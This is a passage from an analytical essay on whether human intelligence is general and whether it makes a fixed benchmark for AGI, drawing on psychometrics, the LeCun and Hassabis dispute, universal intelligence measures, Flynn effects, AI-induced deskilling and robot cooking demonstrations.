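The tests and levels described so far measure how close a machine comes to human intelligence, and most of them depend on the assumption that human intelligence is general. Premise 2 of the reconstructed argument depends on a similar assumption if "diversity" means breadth. The oldest evidence that human intelligence is general comes from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities.

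### What people's test scores show

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had little in common. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in adults. People with large vocabularies are, on average, better at mental arithmetic, rotating shapes in their heads and repeating strings of digits. Nearly all correlations between such abilities are positive, though many are modest.

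Spearman explained the pattern by a general factor, which he named *g*. Statistically, it is a single number for each person that accounts for as much as possible of what the scores have in common. If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, the largest component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5) / 10, or 55%, of the variation in scores. At 0.3 it accounts for 37%. Real sets of tests often give 40 to 50%, so narrower abilities could explain much of the rest. Most versions of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which Hendrycks and colleagues used, therefore keep the broad and narrow abilities and put *g* above them.

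This is good evidence about differences between people, but much weaker evidence about how general a human mind is, because a factor can only summarise abilities in which people differ. If all people were identical, *g* would vanish, but human minds would be just as general. Almost every adult can follow a conversation, recognise a friend from behind and cross a crowded room without bumping into anyone. Such abilities make up much of the human range, but they add little to *g* because nearly everyone has them.

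*g* also does not show that the mind contains one all-purpose mechanism. Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, pointed out in 1916 that tests will also correlate if each draws on many small, independent processes and any two tests share some of them. Suppose the mind has 100 such processes, which vary independently from person to person, and each test uses a random 50. Two tests will share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. Factor analysis would find a strong *g* in these minds, though they contain no general mechanism. The psychologist Han van der Maas and his colleagues later proposed that abilities start out separate and become correlated because each helps the others grow. Reading enlarges a child's vocabulary, for instance, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. It is hard to tell which explanation is right from test scores collected on a single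 day.

### The same analysis of language models

Researchers have applied this method to language models, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (David Ilić, 2023) used public results for 1,232 models on one leaderboard and 88 on another. A single factor accounted for 85% of the variation, far more than in people, and larger models tended to score higher on it. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Ryan Burnell, Han Hao, Andrew Conway and José Hernández-Orallo, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and instead found three factors, interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

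The 85% is less impressive than it sounds. The larger leaderboard used only a few benchmarks, all in text, and many of its entries were far from independent because they were adjusted copies of a few original models. We should also expect a strong factor if developers who spend more on training improve all of a model's abilities at once. The factor would then reflect differences in training across the models as a group. Adding chess programs and AlphaFold to the sample would weaken the factor, because the best chess player in the sample could not answer questions about history.

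Correlations found in people may therefore not hold in machines. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make this point in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* about IQ tests, on which language models can already beat the human average. They argue that the puzzles in these tests correlate at best with one particular kind of cognitive capacity, and only in humans. A machine that solves the puzzles may lack the other abilities that people who solve them tend to have, as GPT-5's uneven scores on Hendrycks's test illustrate.

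### Many abilities and no ladder

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence has no single scale. He compared such a scale to the old ladder of evolution, on which fish lead up to reptiles, reptiles to mammals and mammals to humans. A more accurate picture is a disc that branches outward from the first forms of life, with every living species on the rim, since bacteria and cockroaches have been evolving for as long as humans have. Kelly thinks intelligences branch in the same way. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, because we have many measures for many kinds of thinking and no common one. He writes that a squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns.

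Kelly's conclusion that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept doesn't follow from intelligence having many dimensions. If one system does at least as well as another at everything and better at some things, it ranks higher no matter how we weight the abilities. The weights matter only when each system is better at something, so having many dimensions rules out a complete ranking but still allows some comparisons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which hardly requires a single scale.

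Kelly also denies that humans have general-purpose minds. He places human intelligence in a corner of the space of possible minds, where evolution fitted it for survival on this planet. He adds that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything cannot do each thing as well as a specialist. That is plausible when both have the same resources, but a generalist with more resources can still do better. A modern phone, for example, outperforms the pocket calculators of the 1970s at arithmetic and does many other things too. Kelly's best evidence is that after 200 years of industry, machines as a class beat people at running, lifting and precise cutting, yet no one machine beats an average person at every physical task. This supports Kersting's doubts about a single system better than the argument from dimensions does.

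Chilson and Schwitzgebel give a more careful argument against a single scale. They imagine a researcher who sorts all cognitive work into types, weights each type, scores a system on all of them and combines the results. The system might score 3.56 on this researcher's Model X but get a very different number on someone else's equally plausible Model Y. In the previous section, different aggregation rules likewise produced very different results from the same five scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that treating human tasks as the natural selection does not solve the problem. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling. Humans are helpless in the deep sea, inside the Earth's crust and in most of the rest of the universe, and they cannot sense electrical fields in water.

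In their view, generality is a matter of degree. A system is more general if it can achieve a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments. They call the human pattern of strengths "familiar" and expect AI to stay "strange", with brilliant results alongside mistakes that few people would make. A single bizarre failure or brilliant success is then poor evidence of whether a system has general intelligence. By this reasoning, a machine that cannot bake a pizza might still have a high degree of general intelligence, although it would not have matched a human.

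The two philosophers support their argument partly by citing the psychologist Howard Gardner, who claims that human intellectual skills correlate poorly with one another. That fits badly with the test results that Spearman and his successors found, though it may hold better for skills such as music and movement, which standard tests seldom include. The argument about weights doesn't depend on Gardner's claim. However, the two philosophers also concede that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If nearly every reasonable set of weights gives the same result, the comparison isn't arbitrary. So people can be broader than such machines even if no exact score for breadth exists.

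### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun objects to the word "general". In a talk in Paris while he was at Meta, recorded in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called AGI a misnomer because human intelligence is quite specialised. On a podcast in December 2025, he said humans are terrible at chess because we lack the memory to search through enough possible moves, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He also said that computers mastered calculus decades ago, while robots still can't do what any cat can. At a summit in India two months later, he said people think they are general "because we can only imagine problems we ourselves can understand", as Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports.

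Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied to the podcast on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns. A system is general, he wrote, if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers both brains and large AI models to be approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step calculation. As for chess, he found it more remarkable that people had invented the game, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

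LeCun and three colleagues replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They accept that universal and general intelligence differ. Universal intelligence is the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment, while general intelligence, as Hassabis seems to use the term, is the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They deny that humans have either. They argue that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, its limited time, memory and attention allow it to handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

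Hassabis is right that the two ideas are distinct, but his account of generality is too easy to satisfy. A short program can run every possible program, a little of each at a time, until one of them reproduces the data it was given. If the data came from a computable process, this search will eventually succeed, but it can take an extremely long time because there are 2³⁰⁰ possible programs just 300 bits long, more than the atoms in the observable universe. Hassabis's criterion allows unlimited time and memory, so by that criterion the search is nearly as general as a person. But a person learns useful things within a lifetime, and a criterion that allows unlimited time doesn't account for that difference.

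The standard in LeCun's paper has the opposite fault. Suppose a rule assigns a yes or a no to each possible setting of 100 switches. Most such rules have no pattern, so applying one would require storing about 10³⁰ separate answers, far more than all the world's computers could hold. Neither people nor any other finite system can learn more than a tiny fraction of these rules. If failing to learn them counts against being general, nothing is general and the word is useless. Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method beats any other when we average over all possible problems with equal weight. But most of those problems have no pattern, and hardly anyone has a reason to solve them.

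The chess example concerns how well people perform, not how many things they can do, so it does not settle the matter either. Someone who has learned chess, medicine and plumbing to a moderate standard has a wider range than a program that only plays superb chess. Goldfeder and colleagues have a stronger argument when they say that humans adapt well only within the range of tasks that evolution prepared them for. Hassabis's examples count against this, since humans did not evolve to design airliners. But the examples are not conclusive, because people invent games they can play and tend to work on problems they have some hope of solving, which makes a list of human achievements a biased sample of possible tasks.

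The two men agree more about the facts than their language suggests. Both accept that human minds are finite and somewhat specialised, and Goldfeder and colleagues also credit people with an "incredible ability to adapt and specialize". The two men disagree about what to compare human abilities with. Human abilities look tiny compared with the full range of computable tasks, but broad compared with those of a cat or a chess program. The second comparison is the relevant one for Kersting, who was comparing people with computers that exist or might exist.

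### Adaptation as an alternative goal

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to pursue what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence instead of AGI. A system with this intelligence could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure progress by how quickly it acquires new skills. Like Morris and colleagues, they think no list of skills can be complete. They also expect specialized systems to keep outperforming general ones, and think different systems should handle tasks as different as protein folding and laundry.

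The proposal still relies on the human standard. The first half of the definition uses tasks that people can do and sets the pass mark by how well people do them. The second half depends on which other tasks have "utility", a term the paper does not define. "Speed" is also ambiguous, because a system can learn from few examples and still need weeks of computing. Measuring speed with a single figure again requires choosing tasks and weights, the problem that Chilson and Schwitzgebel described.

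The contrast between specialists and generalists is also less sharp than it first appears. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that one system might match a protein specialist if it contained specialised parts and sent each job to the right one. Such a system could predict how proteins fold and also do laundry, and it would count as general by most definitions. Their argument for specialisation is therefore mainly about how to build a capable system. They recommend models that learn how the world works and can predict the results of an action. LeCun founded a company to build such systems after he left Meta, so he has a stake in which goal the field chooses, just as Hassabis has a stake in AGI.

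### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that makes no reference to people. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, meaning anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The sum runs over every computable environment, and the weight 2^(−K) halves with each additional bit of complexity.

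If there are just two environments, one of 3 bits and one of 10, their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent that scores 0.9 in the simple environment and 0 in the complex one gets a total of 0.9/8, or 0.1125. A second agent that scores 0.5 in the simple environment and 1 in the complex one gets 0.5/8 + 1/1,024, or about 0.063. The first agent's total is much higher even though it fails completely in the complex environment. Complex environments can outweigh simple ones only if there are many of them. If there were 52 different 10-bit environments, and the second agent scored 1 in all of them while the first scored 0, the second would come out slightly ahead.

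This weighting answers the "no free lunch" objection. No learner has an advantage when all problems count equally, but Legg and Hutter's average favours environments with short descriptions, which have patterns to learn. It also uses a rule in place of the arbitrary weights that worried Chilson and Schwitzgebel. Some arbitrariness remains in the choice of programming language, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. The rule also doesn't account for importance, so a trivial game with a short program counts for more than running a hospital.

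Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition as infeasible, since no system with finite resources could do well across so many environments. Legg and Hutter's score allows any degree of success, however, so the objection would apply only if they had set a pass mark close to the maximum. The serious practical difficulty is that no program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can work out the exact score of a person or a machine. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, explains that the agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter named AIXI, is also incomputable, and real systems can only approximate it. The report adds that a specialised method may beat AIXI on a limited set of tasks, but that AIXI is guaranteed to win eventually as the set grows broader.

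The same report bases its working definition of AGI on human ability. Genewein and colleagues adopt the "Competent AGI" level of Morris and colleagues, and cite the universal score only as informal support for the idea of a continuum. They also suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of current and future human interest. This would make the measure more relevant, but it would lose the independence from humans that set it apart.

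### Chollet's measure

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over a stated range of tasks. He argued that skill alone is a poor sign of intelligence because developers can produce it with enough data or write it into a program. If one player becomes good at a game after 20 rounds and another reaches the same level after 20 million, the first has learned far more efficiently. A third player might need no practice because a programmer supplied the winning strategy, in which case the programmer deserves the credit. Chollet's definition therefore accounts for the system's prior knowledge, its experience, and how much the tasks differ from those it has already met.

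This definition is not specific to humans and could be applied to dolphins, with tasks and prior knowledge suited to them. Chollet nevertheless built his test around knowledge that people have from early childhood, such as the idea that objects persist. He reasoned that no learner can start from nothing, because countless rules fit any finite set of examples and something must make the learner prefer some rules to others. A fair test must therefore specify what knowledge it assumes. People cannot unlearn what they know about objects and numbers, so a test that assumed less would give them an advantage that no one could measure, while a test that relied on knowledge foreign to people would put them at a disadvantage. Knowledge common to all people is therefore the practical choice for comparing humans with machines. Chollet also thought that human intelligence was the only kind we understood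 well enough to recognise and measure.

These reasons justify a human test, but they don't show that human intelligence is the highest or central form of intelligence. Chollet himself called human intelligence "general" only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues treat that phrase as a contradiction, but it isn't one if generality comes in degrees. Their other objection, that measuring progress against people restricts the field to human tasks, is fairer. The ARC puzzles, for example, would not reveal whether a system could very quickly learn things no person can learn.

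### Human standards and general ones

Human intelligence can serve as a standard even if it isn't general in any strong sense. Hendrycks's well-educated adult would still be a definite target if LeCun were right that such an adult is a collection of specialised skills. Those skills could also be hard to copy. LeCun thinks human-level AI is still years away, partly because robots lack the physical understanding that evolution gave to cats and people. Baking a pizza, one of Kersting's examples, draws on this kind of understanding.

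A standard can also be general without being human, as Legg and Hutter's formula is. But the formula is a definition and not yet a usable test, because researchers can only run tests on tasks that somebody has selected. They could select tasks by a neutral rule, such as drawing short programs at random, but we might learn little from the results about anything we want machines to do. If they select important tasks instead, the test depends on human interests again. We do not need to resolve this for premise 2, which requires only that one person can learn a far wider range of things than a chess program or a self-driving car can.

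## Whether the human standard stays fixed

A human baseline records what some people could do at one time, and it can go out of date. People may get better or worse at a task, or acquire tools that change how they do it. Researchers may also change their minds about which tasks require intelligence. Premise 1 of the reconstructed argument requires AGI to match human intelligence, and nobody can check whether a machine does if the human standard changes unnoticed.

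### Rising and falling test scores

Scores on intelligence tests rose in many countries for most of the twentieth century. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it systematically in the 1980s. Two large meta-analyses put the gain at about three IQ points a decade, according to *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men born between 1940 and 2000. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* gives three points a decade for the United States but seven or eight for some other nations. *IQ score gains over 65 years worldwide* (Wongupparaj, Kumari and Morris, 2019) compiled results from 744 samples covering 1950 to 2014 for Raven's matrices alone, a family of tests in which people complete abstract patterns.

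Test publishers set the IQ scale so that the average person at the time scores 100, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If scores rise by three points a decade, the median person 50 years later would score 115 on the old scale, higher than about 84% of the earlier population. An unchanged machine that matched the median person at the start would then be at only the 16th percentile.

The rise was uneven, and in some places it has reversed. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review that found falling scores in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a review of tests given to conscripts, reports a rise followed by a decline in Denmark, Finland and Norway. The Danish gains from the 1950s to the 1980s were greatest among low scorers, so a standard based on the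 lower-scoring half of the population would have risen more than one based on the top tenth.

A higher score need not mean more intelligence. Proposed causes of the rise in scores include better nutrition and schooling, which could well improve people's thinking, and changes in how people approach tests, which could raise scores without improving anything else. According to *It Runs in the Family*, no model has fully explained the pattern. If the gains came purely from a rise in general ability, they should be largest on the subtests most closely related to *g*. *To g or Not to g?* checked this with 1,187 children tested between 1957 and 1999, and found that the gains were not strictly proportional to how closely each subtest was related to *g*. Scores on "performance" subtests, such as puzzles, rose more than expected, and scores on verbal subtests rose less.

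Abilities can even move in opposite directions within one occupational group. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* examined Austrian military pilots and air traffic controllers. Their verbal arithmetic scores rose by 2.37 points a year between 1992 and 2007, while their verbal analogies scores fell by 0.30 points a year between 1992 and 2016. These were small, highly selected groups, so we can infer little from these rates about Austrians in general.

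Falling scores are just as ambiguous. Norwegian conscripts' arithmetic and vocabulary scores began to drop sharply in the mid-1990s. The Nordic review cites researchers who attribute this partly to reliance on digital tools for calculation and partly to outdated vocabulary questions. Conscripts who have never seen an obsolete word haven't lost any ability, and those who always calculate on a phone may be out of practice but could presumably relearn mental arithmetic.

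These changes are slow compared with the progress of machines. The best models went from failing ARC-AGI-2 to far outscoring its average human tester in about 18 months, a period in which the Flynn effect would raise the average IQ by less than half a point. Changes in human test scores therefore matter little for claims about the next few years, but more for a forecast like Kersting's, which covers "a long time".

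### How AI changes human skill

Tools can change what people do much faster, and some of these changes persist when people put the tool down. Professional Go players are a clear example. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol, and players soon had access to stronger programs. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. It used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's preferred move. By this measure, the quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply.

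Players also became more original. Shin and colleagues counted a move as novel if it was the first in its game to create a sequence that no earlier game in the data contained. Before the new programs, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points, even though the other moves had improved too.

The players are unlikely to have improved only by memorising the programs' moves. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too, though players may have copied some of them from other programs. Moves after the twentieth also improved, and by that point 99% of games had reached a sequence that was new to the data. An earlier study of Go, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), suggests that players benefit from seeing how a program reasons. Both studies compare periods, so other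 changes in professional Go may have contributed to the improvement. Still, a program built to match the typical professional of 2015 would probably be too weak to match the typical professional of 2021.

In medicine, some evidence points the other way. Doctors who examine the bowel with a camera look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which this software raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. But a 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues compared how 19 experienced doctors performed without such software before and after they had become used to it. Across 1,443 unassisted examinations, the detection rate fell from 28.4% before the software arrived to 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez treats this as a reason for further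 research, since a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI, and measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Among the less experienced doctors, this rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal, which did not differ significantly from the starting rate after adjustment for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

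The two studies also measured different things. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors without AI while they were still using it for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. AI may even help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later independent work, but they studied only six doctors. The effect of AI on unaided skill probably depends on whether people learn from the software or rely on it for detection, and there is no general rate for correcting an old baseline.

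### Contaminated baselines

Language models also make it harder to measure how well people perform unaided. Researchers often recruit test-takers online and pay them by the task, which rewards speed, and the quickest way to answer many questions is now to paste them into a chatbot. Suppose people score 60% on their own, a model scores 90%, and a third of the test-takers secretly submit the model's answers. The measured human score is then 70%, and the model's lead shrinks from 30 points to 20. If the model is worse than people, copying lowers the human score instead, so in both cases the human baseline moves toward the model's score.

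The damage can be greater when models are graded against people's answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 online workers labelled texts on subjective questions, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made workers more confident but no faster, and workers adopted many of them. When the researchers scored models against the resulting labels, the scores for some labels were up to 0.56 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than against labels from unassisted people. A model can therefore appear to match human judgment because the people who labelled the texts had adopted a model's suggestions.

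These workers saw the suggestions by design, so the experiment doesn't measure how often test-takers secretly use chatbots. Secret use is hard to detect when a question has no known right answer, which is the problem *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) addresses. Supervising people in a room prevents most copying, but it costs more and usually means a smaller sample. Researchers can also report the median score, because a few copied tests affect it less than they affect the mean. *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows this, but requires developers to briefly justify a human score that is neither a mean nor the same measure they used for the model.

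### People with their tools

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject unaided people as the standard for AI. On their site AI as Normal Technology, they argue that human abilities depend more on mastery of tools than on biology. A person brought from the prehistoric savanna to the present could not forecast an election, despite having much the same brain as a modern forecaster. AI is one of the tools people can master, so better AI often makes its users more capable. A fair comparison would therefore be between AI and trained people using their tools, and progress in AI could improve the performance of both.

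Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect machines to far outperform people in most fields. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on their work, Narayanan argues that people are weak at chess because their computation is limited, and that most tasks aren't like chess. In forecasting, for example, chance and missing data cause much of the error, and no amount of thinking removes it. He and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

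*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, which expects much faster progress, replies that there is no fixed "human level" in forecasting or anything else. In 1980 the best human forecasters would have seemed to be professional pundits. By 2010 they were "superforecasters", individuals with exceptional records, and by 2020 they were teams of superforecasters. Teams with software now do better still. Anyone who had assumed that the current best was the limit would have been wrong each time, so the AI Futures Project sees no reason to assume it now. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that changing human performance is central to their own thesis.

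Both sides therefore accept that the human standard moves. The history of forecasting is good evidence against treating today's best teams as the limit. But it isn't evidence about whether machines will surpass people who adopt each new tool, because every improvement in that history was in what people could do. Narayanan and Kapoor still need evidence that the remaining errors are mostly unavoidable, and the general point about tools doesn't show that.

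The prediction about forecasting may already be wrong. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *the ai superforecasters are here* reported that people using modified language models were making large profits on Kalshi and Polymarket, prediction markets where users bet on future events. Its author, Scott Alexander, also helped write the AI Futures reply. The traders reported these profits themselves, and traders who lose money are less likely to talk about it. If the profits last, they would be strong evidence against the prediction, since the other bettors are free to use any tools. But Narayanan and Kapoor could count the same success as human, because a trader using a model is a person with a tool.

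The standard is weak because it leaves unclear which tools people may use. If they may use the machine they are competing with, they can copy all its answers, and it can beat them only when they wrongly overrule it. Narayanan and Kapoor partly avoid this problem by specifying "simple" tools, but someone still has to list which tools count and as of what date.

People sometimes get worse results by overruling a machine. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. This was a single trial of an old model, and later doctors may use such systems better, but it shows that a better tool doesn't necessarily improve the performance of the people using it.

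### The charge of shifting the test

Even if people and their tools stayed the same, the standard could move if researchers changed the definition of intelligence. Optimists accuse sceptics of doing this by declaring, whenever a machine passes a test, that the test never required intelligence, and then proposing a harder one. Kersting himself described this pattern in the case of chess. The charge is serious because sceptics who can always propose a harder test never have to admit that a prediction was wrong. But it is difficult to prove, since the field has no agreed definition of intelligence. *KI oder Mensch*, a 2026 essay in the German newspaper taz, notes that even the term "artificial intelligence" has had several meanings in 70 years.

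Sceptics can reply that the earlier tests were poor proxies for general intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 and could do nothing except play chess. Hofstadter's view of what chess takes was reasonable for people, but machines could play it in another way. Narayanan makes a similar point about language models that pass the bar exam, since lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

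A robot race described by taz shows why people add requirements after a success. At a competition in Beijing, the robot Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. It then kept running until it hit an upright gym mat. Nobody tests whether human sprinters can stop, because they all can. Requiring a robot to stop makes explicit an ability that the race took for granted. A new requirement is more suspect if the old test was never meant to cover it, or if ordinary people would fail it too.

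*The Brain is not the Benchmark* (Karger, 2026) illustrates both kinds. Karger, the spokesman for the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, acknowledges that AI-generated videos no longer contain the errors people used to laugh at. He maintains that chatbots merely produce plausible sequences of words and lack reason, by which he means the ability to draw conclusions from principles. People can do this, but he names no task that would show a machine doing it. He also wants AI to be as reliable as a calculator. Karger presents this as a goal for a tool, and it is a sensible one, but no human could meet it, so it would be unfair to use it as evidence that machines fall short of people.

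Calling the old tests poor proxies also means admitting an error. Anyone who thought that chess required general intelligence was wrong about what would be hard for machines, and has some reason to be less confident about the next test. Enthusiasts can move the standard too, by declaring that AGI has arrived and defining it later. Publishing the pass mark in advance, as Marcus and Brundage did with their ten tasks, makes it harder for either side to move the standard. A sceptic who is surprised by progress can also change the forecast without changing the standard. According to taz, the German AI researcher Hans Uszkoreit used to think superintelligence was many decades away, if it came at all. In 2026 he said that he and many others had underestimated the speed of development, though he still thought AGI was a long way off.

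### Frozen and moving standards

One remedy is to fix the standard by naming the people, the date, the task and the tools they could use. Chollet did some of this when he said, in a remark quoted by the journalist Derek Thompson, that AI could not yet do any job from 2022 from start to finish, not even translation or customer support. The date matters because jobs change as software takes over parts of them. If a translator now mostly corrects machine output, a machine that could do that job might still fail at the job a translator did in 2022.

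Keeping the standard fixed makes it possible to measure progress and check claims. Otherwise, a claim that a program has overtaken doctors could become true just because the doctors got worse. Given the Polish detection rates, a program that found adenomas in 25% of comparable examinations would have been worse than the doctors before they used AI, but better than the same doctors working unaided afterwards.

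Fixing the standard at human performance in 2022 makes it hard to update the test. Researchers need new questions because old ones leak into models' training data, but there are no 2022 human scores for the new questions. When psychologists revise an intelligence test, they give the old and new versions to the same people to work out how the scores correspond. AI researchers could do the same, provided that the test-takers do not consult a chatbot.

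An employer deciding whether to replace staff with a machine needs a standard that changes as the staff improve. Suppose the machine's score on some job rises from 50 to 80 over five years, while the staff's score rises from 60 to 85 with new tools. An employer who compared the machine with the staff's old score would wrongly conclude that it does the job better than they do. The machine might still be the better choice because of its cost and speed, and the staff could lose their lead if they stopped learning.

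Kersting did not specify a date or a set of tools for the human standard. If he meant people as they were in 2025, later tests could in principle prove him wrong. If he meant people with whatever tools they have at the time, machines could improve enormously and still not catch up, because people would be using those machines. "If ever" would then be easier to defend, but it would be less of a claim about the limits of machines.

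## Breadth: one system with the abilities of one person

An ordinary adult can cook dinner, drive a car, fill in a form online and sense when a joke would be out of place. Some machines already do parts of this well. If "diversity" in Kersting's remark means breadth, the hard part is getting all these abilities into one machine. Engineers have since worked on most of the examples he gave in 2023, so we can check how well those examples have held up.

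### Moravec's paradox

Kersting considered baking a pizza a bigger obstacle than mathematics. The roboticist Hans Moravec had described the same pattern, which became known as Moravec's paradox, in 1988. He wrote that computers reached adult level at checkers and intelligence tests fairly easily, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement.

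Moravec explained this by evolution. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to refine how animals see, move and grasp. We use these skills without effort or awareness, so we underrate them. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and in Moravec's view it feels hard only because we are still bad at it. An engineer copying human skills should therefore expect the oldest ones to take the most work.

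Our lack of awareness also caused problems for programmers, who cannot write a rule that nobody can state. A cook, for example, cannot put into words how hard to press on the dough. Machine learning avoids this problem because a network learns from examples, but someone has to supply them. Text is plentiful online, but records of what a hand does and feels while it works are scarce. When the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained its model π0.5, it had only about 400 hours of data from the kind of mobile robot it used in its tests.

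Narayanan objects that the paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on and does not predict which ones will be hard. Researchers have little reason to study tasks easy for both people and machines, and they tend to avoid tasks hopeless for both. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so the pattern would appear even if how hard a task is for people were unrelated to how hard it is for machines. The evolutionary explanation also does not fully fit the record. Recognising faces is an ancient skill, yet machines matched people at it in the 2010s, about a decade before they could win medals at mathematical olympiads.

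The availability of data explains the case of faces better, since the internet is full of photographs. It also changes the forecast. We should expect slow progress if robots lag because evolution had a head start of hundreds of millions of years, but if the reason is that nobody has recorded enough hands at work, the gap could close quickly once companies find a cheap way to record them.

### Robots in kitchens

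Most robots in the newest tests run on general-purpose models. Such a model takes in camera images and an instruction in words and outputs a series of movements. Developers train it on a broad mix of data and often train it again on the particular task.

Robot cooking was still at an early stage at the start of 2026. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for the research institute Epoch AI, rated 14 tasks on a scale from "early research stage" to "production deployment", and simple cooking got the lowest rating. To pass, a robot had to make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations. Robots had made a peanut butter sandwich and an omelette, but only specialised kitchen appliances had made pasta or a salad. One robot cooked meat for professional chefs, but people had peeled and cut the ingredients first.

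Later in the year, companies showed robots doing longer tasks. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a robot that fetched bread, heated fried chicken in a microwave and served breakfast in under eight minutes in a model apartment in Wuhan. In December, *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 2026) reported on a film of a robot that made a burger from start to finish and then tidied up. The company shot the film in a single take and sped it up fourfold.

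The nearest match to Kersting's cello example is a robotic hand playing the piano. According to ABP Live's *इस रोबोट ने कर दिया कमाल*, the company Genesis AI showed one in May 2026 and claimed to have taught it to play in an hour. The system worked at 50 to 60% of human speed. The cello is probably harder, because each piano key has a fixed pitch, while a cellist has to find the pitch with the fingers and control the bow at the same time.

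These are all demonstrations. A film of one success proves that a machine can do the task at least once, but we need repeated trials to learn how often it fails.

In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) report such trials for a later model from Physical Intelligence. They tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from its training data, with sequences of three to six instructions, such as putting things away or wiping up a spill. They give no single success rate for all their experiments, but say the rate was often above 90% on tasks from the training data and 60 to 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot.

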